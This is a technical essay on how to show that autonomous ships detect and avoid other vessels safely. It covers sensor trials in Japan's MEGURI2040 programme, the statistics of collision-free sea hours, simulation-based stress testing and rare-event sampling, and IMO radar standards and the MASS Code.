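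Furuno Electric's *無人運航船用のAR（拡張現実）を用いた情報表示システムの開発(2年目)* (2022) shows one encounter from Sunflower Shiretoko's voyage. The camera software detected another large ferry, Sunflower Daisetsu, at 9 nautical miles and correctly identified it as a passenger ship when it was closer. When the ferry left the forward camera's view, the system switched to an infrared camera, which could only tell "ship" from "non-ship".

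This range is long, but it applies to a very large target. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, a 200 m ship seen from the side would span about 20 pixels at 9 miles, while a 6 m boat would span less than one.

Japan Radio set a harder target for the system it tested aboard Hokuren Maru No. 2, which had to detect a boat 10 m long and 2 m high at 3.4 nautical miles or more, with a bearing error of at most 1 degree and a distance error of at most 1%. The project report, 日本舶用工業会's *AI 画像認識を利用した物標検出センサと船上センサのセンサフュージョンに関する技術開発* (2024), explains that this target was chosen because the radar standard does not require detecting a boat this small at this distance, and the boat may not carry AIS.

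The system combines fixed wide-angle cameras with one that can turn and zoom. At 3.4 miles, the boat would appear about 2.5 pixels wide at the zoom camera's widest setting of 63.7 degrees. At the narrowest setting of 2.3 degrees, it would appear about 76 pixels wide, which is plenty for a detector.

But with a view of 2.3 degrees, the zoom camera would need 157 positions to cover the whole horizon. The software therefore points it first at objects without AIS or a radar track that the fixed camera has detected with low confidence, and last at objects with AIS. If neither the radar nor the fixed camera has detected a boat, the zoom camera would find it only by chance, so the system's range for such a boat depends on the fixed camera's weaker, wide-angle view.

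The report lists the detection range of the zoom unit's infrared camera in fog as 5.9 to 10.1 km when visibility is 1.22 km, and 2.4 km when visibility is 0.61 km. A ship at 15 knots takes about five minutes to cover 2.4 km, so this would be a valuable gain over a visible-light camera. However, the table gives no target size, and the ranges come from the stage when the team was choosing its equipment, so they can't replace detection rates measured in fog at sea.

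The 222 m ferry Soleil, which sailed 240 km in the first stage, used eight infrared cameras, six with a narrow view of 8.6 degrees and two with a wide view. Its developers trained the detection software on about 10,000 examples, according to Mitsubishi Shipbuilding's first-year report, *事業内容詳細 1年目報告書* (2021). The software measures the position of each object and corrects for the ship's rolling. The report says it worked as specified in a factory test, which is weaker evidence than a detection rate.

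### The milliAmpere ferry and targets with known positions

To count missed detections, researchers need an independent record of where the other boats were. A team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim has collected such records with milliAmpere, an electric ferry prototype about 5 m long that carries radar, lidar, and visible-light and thermal cameras. The target boats logged their own positions by satellite, so the researchers could compare the tracks from the combined sensor data with the true paths and test what each type of sensor added.

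The ferry was built for a canal crossing of about 100 m, well within lidar range, so its tracking results apply poorly to MEGURI2040's ships, which have to detect boats much farther away. The test method would still suit those ships well. A hired boat with a position logger could cross ahead of Hokuren Maru No. 2 at set distances. If the system detected the boat on all of 50 passes, this would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 6% of such boats in those conditions. Fifty passes would take days or weeks, far less time than is needed to support a claim about collisions.

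### Three million hours

Suppose collisions happen independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of having none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. If a ship has sailed $T$ hours without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

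Showing a rate below one collision per million hours requires $3/T$ to be below one in a million, so $T$ has to be at least 3 million hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so this is 342 ship-years, or 86 years of sailing day and night for MEGURI2040's four ships.

One collision during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and two would raise it to 6.3 million. A ship also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one collision per million hours, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without one. Even a ship ten times safer would have about a 25% chance of a collision during the test.

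### Crewed ships and the hours sailed so far

One collision per million hours is a reasonable target because it is close to the rate for conventional ships. Safety assessments submitted to the IMO for container ships and gas carriers put that rate at very roughly one collision per 100 ship-years, or 1.1 per million hours. An autonomous ship would need 300 ship-years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that its collision rate is no higher.

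This baseline is only a rough guide. Accident databases miss many minor collisions, especially those with small boats, which a poor detector is most likely to cause. They also include collisions in which the other vessel was at fault, and the baseline averages over oceans and crowded bays. A fairer comparison for Genbu would be with crewed container ships sailing between Kobe and Tokyo.

*Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* repeats the estimate that about 80% of maritime accidents are due to human error, a common argument for automation. Software would not necessarily reduce accidents by 80%, because it makes errors of its own and because crews also prevent accidents that no database records.

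MEGURI2040's main demonstration voyages total about 300 hours: up to 216 for the three voyages of Hokuren Maru No. 2, about 40 for Suzaku, 18 for Sunflower Shiretoko and perhaps 20 for Mikage and Soleil together. With no collisions, 300 hours give an upper bound on the collision rate of one per 100 hours. The ships are surely much safer than that, but 300 hours are too few to show it, and the requirement is 10,000 times longer.

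Commercial service adds hours much faster. Even if all four ships had been under automatic control day and night from their entry into service until early October 2026, the total would be less than 24,000 hours. With no collisions, that would put the upper bound on the collision rate at one per 8,000 hours. The real total must be far smaller, since ships spend much of their time in port.

Counting encounters instead of hours gives slightly better evidence of safety. If all 107 of Suzaku's outbound manoeuvres succeeded, the failure rate is below 2.8% with 95% confidence. However, many of these encounters would not have led to a collision anyway, and because the crew took over at times, it is uncertain whether all 107 count as successes for the software.

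### Why an hour at sea may count for less

The formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout testing and that the test conditions match those in which it will later operate, but neither assumption holds for long on a working ship.

Japan Radio's system can receive software updates over the mobile phone network. If developers updated the software every three months, four ships could collect at most one ship-year with each version, which could support a bound of only one collision per 2,900 hours. Requiring developers to discard all earlier evidence after a small correction would be too strict, but a new detector model can miss boats that the old one found, even if its average score is higher. Developers would therefore have to show why hours collected with the old model still count as evidence.

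Pooling the four ships' records is also questionable, because a clean record on one ship is weak evidence about the software on another. Japan Radio supplied the collision-avoidance planner on Hokuren Maru No. 2, and other companies supplied those on Genbu and Mikage. Olympia Dream Seto carries three planners from different developers.

Even a large total may include few hours in bad weather. If a ship spends 2% of its time in dense fog, 3 million hours include only 60,000 in fog. With no collisions, those hours support a bound of one collision per 20,000 hours in fog, which is 50 times weaker than the overall bound. If the crew take over whenever fog comes in, the record contains no evidence of how the software performs in fog.

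The Japanese trials included bad weather. Mikage rolled by up to 35 degrees on its 2022 voyage, and Sunflower Shiretoko met winds of about 20 m/s. These conditions test steering and camera stabilisation more than detection in poor visibility. The route of Hokuren Maru No. 2 is a better test of that. The Nippon Foundation's *Japan's 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification* (2026) describes it as congested with fishing boats and prone to thick fog. But fog around Kushiro occurs mainly in summer, and the test voyages were in October. The summer of 2026 was the ship's first foggy season in commercial service as an autonomous ship, so its records from those months should be among the most valuable in the programme.

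A supervising crew can hide the software's errors. Suppose the crew correct 99 out of 100 errors that would otherwise cause a collision. If the supervised ship has one collision per million hours, its software makes such an error every 10,000 hours. Three million supervised hours without a collision would therefore be good evidence that the ship is safe with its crew, but poor evidence for removing them. Under a draft inspection procedure from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), *自動運航システム等の検査の方法（案）*, the crew carry out all the tasks intended for the system until it passes a check in service, so those early hours test the software only in the background.

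Each trial hour also reveals less when a ship repeats the same route. Olympia Dream Seto keeps passing the same islands and often the same ferries, so after a few hundred crossings, another one adds little information about rare situations. If the detector cannot recognise a type of fishing boat that never works near Shodoshima, the ferry could sail there for decades without revealing the fault. This matters less if the ship will only ever sail that route, which is one reason to approve autonomous ships route by route.

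### Near misses and interventions

Near misses happen more often than collisions, so they provide evidence sooner. The uncertainty of a count of $n$ independent events is about $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a ship has a near miss, defined as passing another vessel closer than a set distance, once per 1,000 hours. In 24,000 hours there would be about 24, give or take 5. If a software update halved the rate, there would be about 12 in the next 24,000 hours. That drop is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, while there would almost certainly be no collisions in either period.

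Near-miss rates are hard to convert into collision rates because the share of dangerous encounters that end in a collision can differ greatly between people and software. On a crewed ship, an officer who has let another vessel get too close will often still see it and turn at the last moment, whereas software that has failed to detect a boat will hold its course. A crewed ship with 100 dangerous encounters, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision in each, would average 0.1 collisions. An autonomous ship with only 20 encounters, but a 1 in 50 chance of collision in each, would average 0.4, four times as many despite its better near-miss record.

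A ship that counts near misses with its own sensors leaves out those involving boats it never detected, so the count would be lowest for the worst detector. To avoid this, somebody has to compare the ship's log with another source, such as shore radar, the crew's look-out or a later review of the recorded camera and radar data.

Crew interventions are even more frequent. If the "few occasions" on Suzaku were three in 40 hours, that would be about one every 13 hours. Most takeovers probably prevent nothing worse than an awkward turn, and a cautious captain will intervene more often than a relaxed one. The rate can also fall because the crew trust the system more and watch it less closely, which could be mistaken for progress. A published target for the operating rate might also discourage takeovers.

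The reason for each takeover is therefore more informative than the total. Developers can replay the situation in a simulator without the crew's action and see how close the ships would have come. Experienced navigators can then judge whether the software's manoeuvre was acceptable. MEGURI2040 already uses such judgements to evaluate its planners, as 國分 describes in *衝突・座礁回避機能（プランナー）の評価手法*. Navigators watch animations of simulated encounters and assess whether the ship avoids the other vessel safely and whether it endangers others nearby. They use a full bridge simulator for cases that are hard to judge from an animation.

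A replay built from the objects that the ship's software recorded will omit any boat the software missed. The crews on the four ships could fill this gap by noting every vessel they see before the system reports it, along with its type, its distance and the visibility. On a route full of fishing boats, a few months of these notes could give a useful estimate of how often the system detects small boats late, long before anyone could estimate the collision rate precisely.

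## Searching simulations for rare collisions: Gaussian processes and temporal logic

Simulated encounters are much cheaper than voyages, but there are too many possible encounters to simulate them all. Fixed sets such as the Imazu problem cover only the cases their designer thought of. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues (2022) developed a method that picks each new encounter based on how close earlier runs came to breaking a requirement. They used it to test the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel.

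### Scoring how nearly a run failed

The method needs requirements that a computer can check. Torben and colleagues wrote theirs in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. In STL, "the ship always stays at least 200 m from the other vessel" becomes

$$\varphi = \square_{[0,T]}\,\big(d(t) \ge 200\big),$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance in metres, $T$ is the length of the run and $\square$ means "at every moment". Each run then gets a robustness score, which for this requirement is the smallest margin during the run:

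$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\,\big(d(t) - 200\big).$$

Suppose the simulator logs distances of 640, 410, 230, 260 and 390 m. The smallest is 230 m, so the score is +30 m and the ship passes the test. In a second run the smallest distance is 185 m, which gives a score of −15 m and a violation. The search needs the score because a pass/fail result would not show how close the first run came to failing.

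The simulator has to log distances often enough for the score to be right. If two ships approach each other at 20 m/s and the simulator logs their distance every 10 seconds, it can record a smallest distance of 215 m when they passed 190 m apart.

STL can also express that something must happen at some point, such as arriving within ten minutes. The score is then the largest margin during the run instead of the smallest. For two requirements joined by "and", the score is the lower of the two. Torben and colleagues wrote requirements for safe distance, completing the mission and following the collision regulations. The developer has to scale margins that have different units, since turning 5 degrees too little and passing 5 m too close are not equally serious.

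A good score is useful only if the requirement covers what matters. For example, the premature turns in the Texas A&M harbour simulation would improve the ship's score for minimum distance, but they would count as failures under a second requirement against turning while the other vessel is still far off.

### Predicting the encounters that nobody has run

A few numbers describe each encounter, such as the other vessel's speed, course and starting position. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the scores from finished runs to predict the score for other values of these numbers and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that similar encounters have similar scores.

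For example, suppose only the other vessel's speed varies, from 5 to 12 m/s. Before any runs, the developer expects scores of about 100 m, with a standard deviation of 100 m. The first run, at 5 m/s, scores +30 m. If the correlation between the scores at speeds $u$ and $5$ is $r = e^{-(u-5)^2/8}$, the predicted score and its standard deviation are

$$\mu = 100 + r\,(30 - 100), \qquad \sigma = 100\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

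The last column of the table gives a pessimistic estimate, two standard deviations below the prediction.

| Speed of other vessel (m/s) | Predicted score (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Pessimistic score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 38 | 47 | −56 |
| 8 | 77 | 95 | −112 |
| 11 | 99 | 100 | −101 |

At 5.2 m/s, even the pessimistic score is positive, so another run there would be a waste. A common rule is to run the encounter with the lowest pessimistic score next, which here is near 8 m/s. This rule favours encounters with a low predicted score or high uncertainty, as does the search by Torben and colleagues.

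The search stops as soon as a run violates the requirement. Otherwise it continues until it has covered the whole range of encounters to the desired confidence level. In the example, this would mean a positive pessimistic score at every speed. Torben and colleagues report that their method verified requirements in a feasible time and found failures that would be difficult to detect manually or by brute force.

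### When the confidence level can mislead

The confidence level depends on the assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. That assumption can be false because collision-avoidance software makes either-or decisions. Suppose the ship turns away from a vessel travelling at 8 m/s and scores +150 m, but holds its course at 8.1 m/s and scores −50 m. After the run at 8 m/s, the Gaussian process in the example would give a pessimistic score of about 140 m at 8.1 m/s, so the search would probably never test that speed. Extra runs around the points where the software changes its decision would reduce this risk.

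The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values for each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations. Two other vessels, each with a speed, a course and two position coordinates, add up to eight parameters and give 100 million. A Gaussian process needs far fewer runs than a full grid, but the number still grows as parameters are added. The result covers only the parameters that the developer included. If every simulated vessel holds its course, the test does not show what happens when one turns unexpectedly.

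Researchers have since used these ideas beyond pre-delivery testing. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes work by Krasowski and colleagues in which software monitors an STL navigation rule while the simulated vessel is under way. The monitor predicts where the vessel could go next and calculates bounds on the score that allow for errors in the vessel model. These bounds hold only with a stated high probability. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses falsification, the search for cases that break a requirement, to train a planner. The final test then needs new encounters, because the planner has already trained on the ones the search found.

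### Training an opponent to cause collisions

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent improves by trial and error, to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. The agent controls disturbances such as the movements of other vessels. In the standard version, it gets a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. If the run ends without a collision, it gets a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the vessels missed each other.

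The penalty for a disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, so the penalties add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.125. Two ordinary disturbances at 0.9 followed by an extreme one at 0.01 have a combined probability of 0.008. If both sequences cause a collision, the agent should prefer the first.

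The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, were tested in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. The researchers also used a variant called differential stress testing to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. A ship's developers could make the same kind of comparison after a software update, to look for encounters that the old version handled safely and the new one does not.

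*Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied AST to a small passenger ferry. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel also studied an autonomous ferry in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*. In ship tests like these, the agent often controlled the other vessel's accelerations directly at short, fixed intervals. This could make the other vessel move jerkily and keep steering at the ship under test, which is unrealistic.

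In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) gave their agent less direct control. It steers two other ships by adding up to five waypoints to each ship's route, and the route can turn by at most 30 degrees at each waypoint. An earlier version that steered only one ship had found only near-collisions, but the version with two caused a collision in 68 of 100 starting situations.

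The ship under test avoided collisions by turning to starboard. When the researchers made it turn to port instead, the same agent caused collisions in only 19 of 100 situations. The agent had trained only against a ship that turned to starboard, so this result did not necessarily mean that turning to port was safer. After further training with both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of 100. A developer who reused an old agent after a software change could therefore wrongly conclude that the change had made the ship safer.

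The 68 collisions are also weak evidence of how well the agent would do in new situations, since the researchers apparently scored it on the same 100 situations they had used for training. They expected an agent with a memory to do better, because the simulator hides some of the ship's internal state. Over five training runs, the agent with a memory averaged 66.8 collisions per 100 situations, against 65.2 for a similar agent without one. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

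Some of these collisions may have been impossible to avoid. Sitorus and colleagues reward the agent for smooth routes and for steering towards an interception, but do not use measured probabilities of how real ships move. The routes may look plausible, but two crews would rarely both keep turning towards the same ship. For cars, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates how likely a skilled, attentive driver would be to prevent each collision. For ships, experienced navigators could take over in a bridge simulator and try to avoid the collisions the agent found.

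### Why random sampling needs 100 million runs

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two help developers repair the software. Estimating collisions per voyage requires the third, which is much harder when failures are rare.

Suppose that one encounter in a million ends in a collision. If developers simulate $N$ random encounters with a collision probability of $p$ each, they can expect $pN$ collisions, give or take about $\sqrt{pN}$. The relative error of the estimate is then

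$$\frac{\sqrt{pN}}{pN} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

An error of 10% requires $pN = 100$, so developers need 100 million runs if $p = 10^{-6}$. At one second per run, this takes 3.2 years on a single processor, or 28 hours on a thousand. To show only that the probability is below one in a million, they need 3 million runs without a collision, by the same $3/T$ rule as for hours at sea.

Even one collision per million encounters may be too many. At Suzaku's rate of 107 avoidance manoeuvres in 20 hours, that would mean about five collisions per million hours, roughly five times the estimate for crewed ships. The comparison is rough because Suzaku's route is busier than average, but a test for such a route should probably aim for one collision in several million encounters.

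Detailed simulations make the problem worse. *Active learning for structural reliability analysis with multiple limit state functions* (2023) estimates the probability of serious damage when a ship hits the foundation of an offshore wind turbine. Each simulation takes about three minutes, so 100 million would take about 570 years on one processor. The researchers therefore train a fast approximation, based partly on a Gaussian process, to replace most of the runs. They vary only the ship's speed and the strength of the steel. An encounter between several ships has many more variables and would be much harder to approximate.

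### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then corrects for this in the result. If $p(x)$ is the probability of encounter $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulation, the estimated probability of a collision is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x_i) = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

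Suppose fog hides a nearby boat in one encounter in 10,000, and one in 100 of those encounters ends in a collision. If no other encounters lead to collisions, the overall probability is one in a million. Developers could simulate 20,000 encounters and hide the boat in half of them. Each hidden-boat run gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. They can expect 100 collisions in the 10,000 runs with a hidden boat, which gives

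$$\hat P = \frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The relative error is again about 10%, but with 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

This works only if the developers know which encounters are dangerous. Suppose that ordinary encounters, with the boat in plain view, also end in a collision one time in a million because of an unknown software fault. The true probability is then twice as high. But the 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 1% chance of including one of these collisions. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate misses half the risk and still appears accurate to within 10%.

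Developers can search for the dangerous encounters first. *Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes* tested a ship's collision-avoidance algorithm with several search methods, including the cross-entropy method. This method starts with random encounters, keeps those that came closest to failure, and fits a new probability distribution to them. It draws the next batch from that distribution and repeats the process. The final distribution can serve as $q(x)$, though it should still include enough ordinary encounters to reveal other kinds of failure.

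*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes the use of importance sampling in simulated air encounters. It warns that neither probability estimates nor stress tests guarantee performance, because they may not cover every scenario.

### Subset simulation: six stages of one in ten

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For a one-in-a-million collision, it can use six stages with a probability of one in ten each:

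$$P = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6 \mid F_5) = 0.1^6 = 10^{-6}.$$

Here $F_1$ might mean that the ships pass within 900 m, $F_2$ that they pass within 500 m, and $F_6$ that they collide. The developer does not have to choose these distances in advance. The software first simulates 1,000 random encounters and picks the 100 with the smallest passing distances. If those 100 distances are all below 900 m, 900 m becomes the first threshold.

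The software then makes small random changes to the 100 encounters, following a rule that preserves the relative frequency of common and rare encounters. It rejects any change that takes the passing distance back above 900 m. Once it has 1,000 encounters within 900 m, it again picks the closest 100 and sets the next threshold. It repeats this until at least a tenth of the encounters end in a collision, and uses the actual share of collisions for that last stage.

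Six stages of 1,000 encounters need 5,500 runs, because each later stage reuses 100 encounters from the one before. If the encounters within each stage were independent, the relative error would be

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{1 - 0.1}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 23\%.$$

Reducing the error to 10% would take about 30,000 runs. The actual number is higher because encounters made by changing earlier ones resemble each other, but still far below 100 million.

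Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, applied the method to aircraft that might come too close to each other and found that it can reduce the number of runs by a factor of ten or more. The reduction is larger for rarer events. By the same calculation as above, subset simulation needs about 13 times fewer runs than random sampling for a one-in-a-thousand event, and over 3,000 times fewer for a one-in-a-million event.

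For ships, passing distance may be a poor guide to the most dangerous failures. A ship might pass every boat it detects at a distance of 500 m or more, then hit the first one it fails to detect. Focusing the search on the closest safe encounters would not help find that collision, because their geometry does not make a missed detection more likely. Developers could instead set the stages by how late the ship detects the boat, for example with 5, 4 and then 3 minutes left.

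### Taking encounters from AIS records

Importance sampling and subset simulation both require data on how common each encounter is in real traffic. AIS records are an obvious source, but replaying them unchanged is a problem because each recorded ship reacted to the vessel that was there. If the autonomous ship takes that vessel's place and turns two minutes earlier, the recorded reaction no longer makes sense.

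*Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation* uses AIS data to build a model of how other ships react. The model gives probabilities for which side another ship will pass on and at what distance. It combines a neural network with simpler linear models that people can interpret. In a simulation, the other ship can then respond to the autonomous ship's manoeuvre, and its response can vary between runs.

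Many small boats carry no AIS, so an estimate based only on AIS data may be accurate for cargo ships but far too low for all traffic. Developers could cover these boats with shore radar or counts by human observers.

*Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) bases its tests on past collisions. These cases show how real encounters go wrong, which ordinary traffic records seldom do. They do not show how often similar encounters ended safely, so they are better for finding failures than for estimating their probability.

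### Perception errors that last a minute

The tests so far mostly concern how ships move, but the estimated risk also depends on what the simulated ship can detect. The simplest simulations give the avoidance software the true position of every vessel. Others add random errors, as the harbour simulation did for radar. In reality, errors often persist because they have a lasting cause, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens.

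The difference can be enormous. Suppose a ship has one minute to detect a boat. Its camera takes one picture per second, and the detector misses the boat in 10% of pictures. The ship fails if the detector misses the boat in all 60 pictures. If the chance that a miss is followed by another is $a$, the probability of failure is $0.1 \times a^{59}$.

| Average length of a gap in detection | Chance of another miss after a miss | Chance of missing the boat for the whole minute |
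|---|---|---|
| 1.1 seconds (independent misses) | 10% | $10^{-60}$ |
| 2 seconds | 50% | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 20 seconds | 95% | 0.5% |
| 100 seconds | 99% | 5.5% |

The detector has the same recall in every row, finding the boat in 90% of pictures. If misses were independent, the ship would practically never miss the boat for a full minute, but with gaps averaging 20 seconds, it would do so in one encounter in 200. In a simulation with perfect detection, the chance would be zero. SeaShips-C and LaRS score pictures one at a time, so we cannot tell from their results which row is closest to reality.

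Errors with a common cause also make a second sensor less useful. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of boats independently, both miss the same boat 1% of the time. Suppose instead that heavy rain falls 5% of the time and makes each sensor miss 90% of boats. Each sensor must then miss about 5.8% of boats in dry weather to miss 10% overall. Both sensors now miss the same boat 4.4% of the time, over four times as often, and nearly all of these cases occur in the rain.

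The choice of error model also affects which failures a stress test finds. AST looks for likely failures. If the model treats detection errors as independent, a minute of missed detections has a probability of $10^{-60}$, so the agent would get a large penalty for it and learn to cause collisions another way. If the model includes fog that can hide a boat for a minute, the same failure becomes one of the most likely. In the tests by Sitorus and colleagues, the agent controls only the routes of other ships, so it cannot create this kind of failure.

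Some researchers have included perception in such tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry*, a thesis, uses AST to test how a ferry of the kind that the Norwegian company Zeabuz is developing perceives its surroundings. The results were promising, but the thesis calls for further study of the method's ability to find unforeseen failures. For cars, *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) models each vehicle's awareness of the others. It estimates the collision risk during a lane change with a method similar to subset simulation, which copies the simulated runs that come closest to a collision.

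Torben and colleagues' method could handle a lasting gap in detection with two extra parameters, when the boat disappears and how long it stays hidden. The search would then show how long a gap the ship can tolerate in each encounter. To turn this into a probability, developers need to know how often gaps of that length occur. They could measure this separately in clear weather, fog and rain, using test boats that log their own positions, as in the milliAmpere trials.

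The results could also connect the tests of the detector with those of the avoidance software. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) builds the safety argument for a ferry from contracts, which state what each part of the system guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The avoidance software's contract might assume that the detector never loses a boat within half a mile for more than 10 seconds. Simulations with detection gaps of up to 10 seconds can test whether the ship stays safe under that assumption. Checking whether the detector meets this limit in fog is a separate test that needs recordings from real fog.

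## What the rules ask for: radar standards, class rules and the MASS Code

A limit such as "the detector never loses a boat within half a mile for more than 10 seconds" is only useful if someone with authority accepts it as good enough. The IMO set minimum detection distances for radar long ago. For cameras with learned detectors, however, each ship's developer and the country that registers the ship decide the figures under the IMO's new MASS Code.

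### A 10 m boat at 3.4 nautical miles

IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), usually cited as MSC.192(79), covers radars installed on ships since 1 July 2008. The table gives its minimum detection distances in nautical miles, for an antenna 15 m above a calm sea in dry weather. The last column comes from IMO's *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971).

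| Target | Height above sea (m) | X-band | S-band | 1971 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 5 | 8 | 8 | |
| Small vessel with radar reflector | 4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | |
| Buoy with corner reflector | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | |
| 10 m vessel without reflector | 2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3 |
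| Typical channel marker | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | |

A ship at 15 knots takes nearly 14 minutes to reach a stationary boat 3.4 miles away, or about 7 if the boat is approaching at the same speed. The table has no minimum for a kayak or a 6 m boat.

A target counts as detected if it appears in at least 8 of 10 sweeps, with a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000. Both figures are necessary because a more sensitive setting picks up more noise as well as weaker echoes. If the false-alarm figure applies to each patch 30 m deep and one degree wide, a radar set to 12 miles checks about 267,000 patches per sweep and shows about 27 false echoes. Random noise rarely appears in the same patch eight times out of ten, so a tracker can filter out most of these echoes.

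The IMO standard also limits errors in bearing to 1 degree and errors in distance to 30 m or 1% of the range scale, whichever is greater. The radar has to separate two targets at the same distance if they are 2.5 degrees apart. At one nautical mile, that is 81 m, so an approved radar may show two fishing boats 70 m apart as one.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2013), known as IEC 62388, sets out laboratory and field test methods for these requirements and the results a radar must achieve. A single run of ten sweeps would be a weak test, because a radar that shows the target in only 60% of sweeps would still pass 17% of the time, and one that shows it in 90% would fail 7% of the time. Repeated runs reduce both errors.

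### Rain and waves: a duty to report, without a minimum

The distances in the table apply only without rain and sea clutter, and the IMO standard sets no minimum distance for bad weather. Instead, the manufacturer must state in the user manual how much detection worsens in light rain (4 mm/h), heavy rain (16 mm/h), sea states 2 and 5, and combinations of these. Testers measure the distance at which the radar first detects a benchmark target in these conditions. According to *IMO Performance Standard for RADAR*, tests for small targets in sea and rain were among the major changes when IEC 62388 replaced several older standards.

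Under the ITU's rain formula, rain of 16 mm/h weakens a 10 GHz signal by 0.4 dB per kilometre. A radar that can just detect the 10 m boat at 3.4 miles in dry air would detect it at about 2.7 miles in that rain, and at about 1.2 miles in the 100 mm/h rain of the Texas A&M simulation. These figures leave out echoes from the rain itself, which could shorten the distances further. The standard's "heavy rain" is therefore fairly mild compared with a tropical downpour, in which an operator can't rely on the manual's figures.

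### Whether cameras have a comparable pass mark

The MASS Code sets no detection distance, detection rate or false-alarm limit for cameras. The IMO has had a performance standard for night-vision equipment on high-speed craft since 2000, but that equipment displays a picture for a person to watch, so the standard does not test whether software can detect a boat.

The closest thing to a pass mark in the Japanese trials was Japan Radio's own target for its cameras, which was to detect a 10 m boat at 3.4 miles. The distance and permitted errors almost exactly match those in the radar standard. Contrary to the project report, the standard does require radar to detect such a boat at this distance, though only in calm, dry conditions.

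A pass mark is easier to set for radar than for a learned detector. The strength of an echo depends mainly on the target's radar cross-section, height and distance, so one test target can represent many real boats. A learned detector may find a white motorboat but miss a grey one of the same size because few grey boats appeared in its training images.

A camera test would therefore need many different boats. If a detector finds all of 29 boats chosen at random from those on the route, we can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of such boats in the same conditions. Testing four sizes of boat in three levels of visibility, by day and by night, would take 24 sets of 29 encounters, or 696 in total. That is expensive but feasible, and several manufacturers could share the recordings as long as none of them trained on them.

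### The MASS Code: which ships and what kind of rule

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. In practice, these are ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The committee also invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code exempts warships and high-speed cargo craft.

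The Code does not cover much of the traffic and testing described so far. It excludes passenger ferries such as Olympia Dream Seto. SOLAS chapter I generally concerns international voyages, so Japan's coastal cargo ships come under national rules. For ships within its scope, the Code applies to each automated function separately, even if a crew on board does everything else.

The Code is goal-based, which means it states the result a ship must achieve and leaves the method open. The goal for navigation is "to provide for safe navigation". This goal is broken down into functional requirements, including that the system maintains adequate situational awareness. The "expected performances" under these requirements are the most detailed level, and include continuously monitoring all the information needed for safe navigation and predicting how the situation will develop. They contain no numbers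 for detection.

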